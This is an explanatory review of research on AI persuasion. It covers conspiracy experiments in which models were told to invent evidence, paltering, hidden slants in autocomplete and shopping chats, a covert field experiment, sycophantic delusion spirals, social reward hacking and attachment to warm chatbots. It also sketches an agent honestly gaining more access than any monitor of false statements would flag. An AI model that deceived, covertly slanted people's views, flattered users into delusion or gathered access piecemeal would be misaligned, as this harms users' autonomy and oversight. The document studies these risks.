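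The researchers then told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims one by one. After this correction, belief in the first experiment fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the conversation with the AI, then fell to 10 after the correction. The correction came immediately, from a model with access to the whole conversation, including the instructions to mislead. Corrections outside the laboratory rarely have such good conditions.

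People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts. After hearing the case against their theory, far fewer were willing to share a post supporting it. Hearing the case for it had much less effect on what they would share, even when it had changed what they believed.

### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the conversations now raised belief by only 4.6 points. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before.

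Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect.

It could do this by paltering, which means misleading people with a selection of true statements. Even without the accuracy instruction, the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. A safeguard that checks each claim separately would find little wrong with many of these conversations, even though their conclusion was false.

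An instruction in the prompt also cannot protect people from the person who writes the prompt. The fourth experiment tested four of the most advanced models at the time, again allowing them to invent evidence. Three raised belief substantially: Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Its developer had evidently trained it to resist such instructions more than the other models did. Lying more did not make a model more convincing. About 89% of Gemini's claims for the theories were false, compared with 41% of Claude's, but Claude raised belief more.

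### Persuasion that needs no lies

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that a capable AI could be extremely persuasive even if its developer prevented it from making false claims or using true ones to mislead. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to show them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it really is. An AI that was better than people at finding actions that benefit both sides could therefore persuade more effectively than they do while staying honest. Binder treats this as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could become, since any skill at manipulation would add to it.

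Two parties can make only so many useful deals with each other. Binder therefore compares the strongest persuaders to market makers, traders who offer to both buy and sell shares and earn the difference in price. A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and gain something from each one. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the group, from 45 among 10 people to 4,950 among 100.

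Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. Seniority largely decided committee seats, so senators often sat on committees that did not suit them. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap, though many of them disliked and distrusted him. The senators got seats they valued more, and Johnson gained influence over people who would want further favours.

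On this view, deals that are good for each person can together concentrate power in a way that nobody wants. Someone who refuses a deal gives up all its benefits but does almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Competing AIs might offer better terms and limit each other's power, though Binder doubts that they would stay evenly matched.

This argument is theoretical. The policy experiments do not test it, because participants gained nothing by changing their views. The argument also assumes a system that has information about many people's circumstances and can deliver what it offers. A model in a single 14-minute chat cannot meet these requirements, though an AI agent that works across a whole organisation comes closer.

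If Binder is right, safeguards aimed only at lying would miss this kind of influence. An agent might ask an engineer for access to more of a company's files and truthfully explain that this would save an hour a day. Similar requests to other staff might be just as honest and sensible. A monitor that looked for false statements would pass them all, even if the agent ended up with far more access than anyone would have granted at once. To prevent this, an organisation would have to limit the total access an agent can acquire and make somebody responsible for tracking it. Making the agent disclose its aims would help less than one might hope, since senators could see what Johnson was gaining and still traded with him.

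### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measured what people said they thought just after one conversation. The effects on what people do can follow a different pattern. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

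The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. With so few strategies to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate link between the two effects. Still, the number of claims, which explains much of the change in opinion, seems to explain little about whether people act.

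AI's lead over humans extends to at least one kind of action, donating to charity. For the last of their four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Giving away part of a £1 windfall is an easy decision, so the result is little evidence of how AI would affect large gifts or votes.

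### How long the effects last, and who listens

Most of the change in policy opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new £1 decision about four and a half months later. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained after a month. By contrast, the effect of the 2024 conspiracy conversations did not fade over two months. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make changes in policy opinions last.

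The researchers also paid people to take part, while in ordinary life anyone can end the chat. An eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues found that openly persuasive conversations rarely come about naturally. People may also resist more when they distrust the source, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found for chats about economic policy. None of these experiments shows that AI changed an election result.

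Paying study participants to attend to what an AI writes is less of a problem for conclusions about oversight, because many overseers read AI output as part of their jobs. Overseers may have some characteristics that protect them from persuasion and others that don't. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

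## Influence while the AI is helping with something else

Only about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. In most of the others, people wanted help with something else. An assistant can still shift their views while it helps, without openly arguing for anything.

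### Routes that need no argument

A town official might use an AI assistant to prepare a memo on speed cameras. The assistant could suggest an ending to a sentence the official has begun. When summarising ten studies, it could leave out the two on cost. It could list cameras first among the options, or call them "proven" and the alternatives "untested". A week later, while helping with the budget, it could mention that cameras pay for themselves. The official did not ask for any of these opinions, and might agree with every sentence.

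Readers have the least chance to object to a summary, because they can't see which studies it left out. Editing can also change what a text says without anyone intending it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), several language models edited people's essays about self-driving cars. Whichever model did the editing, the edited essays moved towards supporting the cars and differed greatly from the final drafts people wrote themselves.

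Ordering and framing are easier to compare, because both have measurable effects on what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to pick a book from a real catalogue, and each participant would then receive the book they picked. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers scored detection by asking participants which books the system had favoured and calculating the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed nothing scored zero.

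| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

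Placing the books first had little effect, and chance could explain the difference between the search page and the neutral chat. What the model said about the books mattered far more. Hiding the intent roughly halved the number of people who noticed it, but also reduced the model's success by about a third. Even when labels showed exactly which books the seller was promoting, more than half of people still chose one of them.

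After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. About a third kept the book, with no clear difference between conditions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Most of these choices pass the earlier test of whether people stand by a change once they know its cause. But the stakes were a dollar and an e-book, and any book in the catalogue might have been a reasonable choice.

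### Writing with a slanted assistant

Autocomplete puts the AI's words into the user's own argument. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large experiment on whether this changes opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help, and the rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text about a second and a half after they stopped typing. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant favour the view that social media is good for society, and in the other, the view that it is bad. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model tended to follow the writer's own opinion.

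People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and people with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post.

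Participants' opinions also shifted, though less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted answers by about 0.2 standard deviations. Few people noticed the slant. Of those whose view the assistant supported, 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed.

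The researchers in this experiment did not ask for opinions before the task, and the suggestions might simply have given people new information. Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, again including Jakesch and Bhat, addressed both weaknesses. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had autocomplete that favoured testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group's. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

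In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, a member of the team, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. As before, most people saw no problem with the suggestions, and about three-quarters called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

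Opinions also changed among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions. That fits the idea that reading a suggestion is enough to shift opinions, but this group selected itself, so it may differ from the control group in other ways.

### Why warnings might fail

Williams-Ceci and colleagues name three possible psychological causes, though they did not design their experiments to identify the cause. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, because a mismatch is uncomfortable. They may read their own text as evidence of what they think. Or the suggestions may make one side's arguments come to mind more easily.

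Interviews give some idea of how this feels to the writer. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played back a recording of each session and asked what the person had been thinking. Several had stopped to work out their next point when a finished sentence appeared. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Checking whether they agreed with a sentence took less effort than composing one, so they did that instead. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything.

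This may explain why warnings fail. A warning prompts people to look for claims they disagree with. But writers agree with many sentences they would never think to write, and an assistant can change the balance of an essay using only those. A writer can have good reason to accept each suggestion even when the accepted suggestions as a whole are slanted.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions and found that people wrote more about the topics the assistant had suggested, even in the text they typed themselves. The writers' own choice of topics may explain some of that link, because the assistant based its suggestions on what they had already written. The sessions came from the 2023 experiment, so this is not an independent replication. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies, and in each the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant.

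### A slant that nobody ordered

Ordinary assistants can change the opinions in a text without being told to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph.

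Other people then read both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. In a repeat of the experiment, writers who were warned that this tends to happen did not edit more or choose the AI version less.

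Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not clearly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several versions and picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's own stance cut it by more than half, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. This was probably because those versions also sounded less clear and confident. A developer who trains on users' approval would therefore have a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

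These experiments measured how readers saw the writers, not whether the writers' own opinions changed. AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than human-written ones on average, and 2.9 points further when the AI had most distorted the writer's paragraph. A manager who reads AI-assisted memos may likewise overestimate how sure the staff are.

AI help may also make a text less opinionated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a much smaller experiment in which the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a model than among people who wrote without one. The two results may be compatible, because Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, which it could then amplify, whereas people who leave most of an essay to a model may never tell it their position.

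### Judgement biases that grow between people and AI

The AI in these experiments influenced people through words. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found, in a series of experiments with 1,401 people, that an AI's verdicts alone can also change how people judge things for themselves.

In the first experiment, fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time, a very small bias. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The human answers were noisy, and when a model can learn little from the faces, it can predict noisy answers better by giving the more common answer more often. In an extreme version,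 the researchers trained a model on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", and it classified every group as sad.

A new group of people then did the task with the biased model. They gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. When the two disagreed, people switched about a third of the time. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's, also became more biased. They said "sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the model and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials. When the partner was another human, people switched in only 11% of disagreements and did not become more biased.

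Both the bias in the answers and the label on them affected how quickly people became biased. People who worked with the model but thought it was a person became biased more slowly, reaching 55%. So did people who received human answers that the researchers had labelled as AI.

The same process can improve judgement. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and a biased one that guessed about 25 points too high. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased one raised their own estimates by about 2 points, and by 5 in a longer follow-up with only that algorithm. By the researchers' measures, the accurate and biased algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People who rely on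 feeling influenced will therefore tend to miss harmful influence.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people more often picked a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change.

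The researchers call this a feedback loop, but the experiment with faces ran through it only once, from people to a model to other people. Nobody retrained the model on the answers of the people it had biased, so the idea that the bias would keep growing is an untested prediction. The displays were also brief and hard to judge, which gives people good reason to rely on a partner. The researchers found the effects of the biased and accurate algorithms again in follow-ups of 50 people each, but those are not independent replications.

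Evidence from writing tasks is mixed. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a study of AI-assisted peer review in German in which no gender bias passed into students' text, probably because the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias. It also describes an experiment by Baumler and Daumé III in which people wrote stereotyped stories even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype. An unbiased assistant does not necessarily remove the biases people already have.

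### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all these experiments, the researchers set the task and the AI's output was part of it. Velez and colleagues instead ran a field experiment in which people chose what to talk about. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and people could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their trust in the assistant rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

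The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to the three groups described earlier. Of these, 1,422 had the assistant that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, and 632 of the others had one open conversation at the end. The covert assistant had a confidential instruction to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation and "weave in one or two sentences" supporting its assigned side, at most once per conversation. It was to add nothing if there was no natural opening. A second model checked the remarks and removed some that sounded forced.

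The researchers chose basic income to give the hidden argument a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, it has supporters in both parties, and it relates to many everyday subjects. They expected almost everyone in the hidden-argument group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page, for all groups. By the end, 60% had encountered at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching the same share without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

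Besides the 40% who never encountered the topic, some people encountered it but never saw the assistant clearly argue its assigned side. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and it sometimes hedged, especially when it was supposed to argue against the policy. Only 44% of the group, and about half of those who completed the final survey, had a conversation in which it clearly argued its assigned side.

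The hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of a gradual build-up, though effects this small are hard to detect even with thousands of people. The researchers also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

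### The side test on social media

A weak instruction or a weak model could also have produced such a small effect, but a side test makes this less likely. During the habituation weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the other half it gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

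Users did not know about the slant in this test either, but the topic was certain to come up. The effect was five times as large as in the eight weeks of hidden argument, and close to the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found for autocomplete on a similar question. It faded to about 0.03 after nine weeks, which could be chance. The researchers had not registered this test in advance. They also compared the slanted assistant with a balanced one, which may itself have shifted opinions, so the result does not measure the total effect of talking to the slanted assistant.

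### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade people both effectively and secretly by changing a chatbot's instructions. Compared with the control group, the hidden-argument group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Each difference was between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. The researchers take this as a sign that manipulation would drive customers away. That seems a weak deterrent, because the group trusted the assistant as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages.

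Some features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers paid people for each week they held at least ten conversations and redesigned the platform to create openings for persuasion. Other features probably made the effect smaller. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, the assistant could make only one brief remark in a relevant conversation, and nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive. A company willing to take more risks could relax each of these limits.

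The experiment also covered only one policy. An assistant with a general political slant would have more chances to influence people, because it could adjust its answers on crime, schools, wages and the news. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would also have more chances to catch it, since they could compare its replies to the same questions over time. That argument about detection is reasonable, but the experiment did not test how far many small shifts at once would move a person's outlook. It also didn't test decisions at work, where people ask an assistant for a recommendation and then act on it.

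### Exposure as the limit on hidden persuasion

Reach explains only part of the gap between the hidden argument and the open conversation, because the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations even for people who received the argument. The amount and timing of exposure probably explain much of the rest. When the hidden-argument assistant raised basic income in a conversation, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants also answered the survey right after the open chat, but they might have seen a hidden remark weeks earlier. Among people who had talked about a relevant subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, twice the figure for everyone who received it. This is only suggestive, because those people were not a random group, but it fits the fading seen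 in the side test.

In the other experiments, unlike the field experiment, the AI's output was part of the task. A writer who uses autocomplete reads the AI's view of the question at every pause, and a shopper hears about the sponsored books while choosing one. Both then act on the AI's words immediately, by writing an argument or picking a product. Hidden persuasion can therefore be strong in tasks like these and weak when the topic has to come up first. The effect may not last, and the autocomplete experiments can't show whether it does because they measured opinions only shortly after people finished writing.

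Much work with AI, like the writing and shopping tasks, involves reading what the AI writes. An employee who asks for a summary has to read it, and someone who must approve an agent's next step has to read what the agent proposes. An assistant with a slant on the question would not need to wait for a chance to express it. People at work also have reasons to accept what the AI gives them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

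## Attachment and belief in long-running conversations

Most of the experiments so far consisted of one conversation or one writing task. Outside the lab, some people talk with a chatbot for hours a day, or confide in it every evening for months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products designed for companionship.

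### How a delusion could grow in conversation

In *Technological folie à deux* (2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose that a chatbot and its user can strengthen a false belief together. The title borrows a psychiatric term for two people who share and reinforce the same delusion. The loop works roughly like this:

1. The user offers an idea. For example, someone whose colleagues went to lunch without them asks whether the team is trying to exclude them.
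2. The model affirms the idea and elaborates on it. Training on approval favours agreement, so the reply may treat the suspicion as reasonable and add a motive, such as envy.
3. The growing conversation makes further affirmation likelier. A chatbot receives the whole conversation again each time it writes a reply, and after several pages that treat the exclusion as a fact, the most natural continuation treats it as a fact too. A memory feature can carry this over into new conversations.
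4. Outside correction fades. The user now has what looks like an independent opinion in support of the belief, and may spend more time with the chatbot and less with people who would disagree.

The loop that Glickman and Sharot proposed requires someone to retrain a model on biased answers. This loop can run within a single conversation because it changes only the text of the conversation.

Human habits also contribute. People favour evidence for what they already believe, and they tend to take fluent, confident writing as a sign of knowledge. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greater for people with psychosis, who often reach firm conclusions on little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer friends to ask.

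To test part of the idea, Dohnány and colleagues (2025) simulated 300 conversations that began with the worry about lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played users with different degrees of paranoia. Another played chatbots with six different styles, and a third rated the paranoia in each message. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply from the other. In the preprint, the coefficient for the user's effect on the chatbot (0.52) was larger than the coefficient for the reverse (0.37). So a model can become more paranoid in response to a paranoid user, at least when its instructions allow it. The simulation is weak evidence about people, since a language model played the user and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia.

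### Documented cases and unknown causes

The best-documented case is in the New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), which analysed the full transcript of ChatGPT's conversation with Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Brooks began by asking a question about pi. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical framework. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He gave up the belief after describing it to Google's Gemini, which had not seen the earlier conversation and put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

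The reporters then gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the transcript to continue. Both went along with the delusion, much as ChatGPT had. This fits the third step of the loop well, because Gemini had been sceptical when it started a new conversation.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Dohnány and colleagues cite news reports of a chatbot that encouraged a man who wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and of a mother whose lawsuit blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. Two of the researchers also work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

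None of this shows how often the chatbot was the cause. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk a lot, so hundreds of hours of chat could be a symptom of the illness. A chatbot might also bring on an episode that would otherwise have come later, make it worse, or merely supply the subject of the delusions, as radio and television did for earlier patients. Researchers can't ethically settle the question by trying to induce delusions in volunteers.

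Many chatbot users would experience psychosis even if chatbots did nothing to cause it. About 3% of people have psychosis at some point in their lives, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when Dohnány and colleagues wrote. If those users resembled the general population, about 21 million of them would experience it at some point in their lives.

Estimates of frequency differ partly because they count different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users, including people who were already ill. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in *In Search of AI Psychosis* (2025), asked blog readers about people close to them. He estimated that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people a year develop psychosis linked to AI, depending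 on how strictly he defined it. His estimate relies on readers' judgements about the cause. Neither estimate measures how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot.

### When the relationship shapes what the user wants

Long-term use can also change ordinary preferences, such as whom someone turns to after a bad day. Kirk and colleagues argue that this calls for a different approach, which they call socioaffective alignment. It means aligning an AI system with a person's goals while accounting for how the two influence each other socially and emotionally.

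Satisfying a user's preference is a poor test of whether a chatbot benefits them when their relationship with the chatbot produced that preference. Suppose someone starts using a chatbot to rehearse difficult conversations with friends, and three months later would rather spend the evening with the chatbot than with friends. Because it is always available, the chatbot now gives them what they want and gets top ratings, even though it has failed to help them with what they originally came for.

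Kirk and colleagues call one harmful form of this "social reward hacking". A system uses social cues such as flattery to gain short-term rewards, like longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. This can happen without either the system or the user intending it.

A changed preference does not prove harm, as the example of Bob and exercise showed. Kirk and colleagues suggest looking at three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy and connection to others. These are harder to measure than ratings, and they can conflict. For example, a patient, agreeable AI companion may make someone feel connected in the short term but leave them less able to handle a disagreement with a friend.

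### What happens over weeks of use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because everyone used the chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

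People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to chat, and those having a bad month may have chatted more. The result therefore doesn't establish that longer use caused harm, though it is often cited as evidence that it did. Participants were randomly assigned a type of conversation and either voice or text. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less dependent. Voice users did somewhat better than text users at the same amount of use, though this advantage shrank among heavy users. These comparisons also need care because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the voice modes had increased.

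Trials can reveal more about loneliness when some participants don't use a chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

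In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, and the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after the first and second weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a four-week follow-up found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. With only 183 participants, the trial could easily have missed modest effects in either direction.

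Some results are positive. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested a wellbeing app called Flourish on students at three American institutions. After six weeks, students with access to the app reported more positive emotion and less loneliness than those on a waiting list. Unlike a general assistant, the app was built to improve wellbeing, and a waiting list doesn't control for the expectation of getting help. Two of the researchers are employees and board members of the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it, although independent colleagues collected the data.

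### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk also led a much larger trial with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In it, 2,028 adults talked with a version of the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the coldest were formal and distant. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

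In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4. Over the same weeks, participants felt increasingly sad when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The warm versions also raised interest in future AI companionship by nearly 6 points more than the cold ones did. Because the researchers assigned warmth at random, this change in what people wanted directly supports the socioaffective argument.

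Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm, but Kirk and colleagues found that new models had been getting warmer each year. They point out that developers usually collect preferences after short interactions, when warmth is most appealing.

Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the personal conversations were less beneficial rather than harmful, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the groups in this comparison.

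The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. Individual ratings are noisy, so some people would fit this description by chance. The comparison between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked with a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person fitted the description.

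Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most of these outcomes. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and their feelings of closeness similarly depended more on repeated use than on whether the model had personal information. So switching off memory would probably not prevent attachment.

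Chatbots that readily agree with people may affect how those people see their other relationships. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use none. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. When another 500 people tried all three styles, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

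People also act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. In a control group that had only talked about hobbies, 60% said the same, which suggests that people readily report following advice. The advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing compared with the chat about hobbies.

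In the steering trial, people who used warm versions for a month were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are actually conscious than people who used cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect. A product's friendliness is not evidence that it is conscious, but people who come to believe that AI is conscious may feel differently about shutting a model down.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

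OpenAI learned how attached some users were to GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model from ChatGPT without warning. The company had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Users protested the removal on Reddit and X, many under the slogan "keep4o". For *Why GPT-4o's sudden shutdown left people grieving* in MIT Technology Review, Huckins (2025) interviewed several deeply affected users, most of whom regarded the model as a romantic partner.

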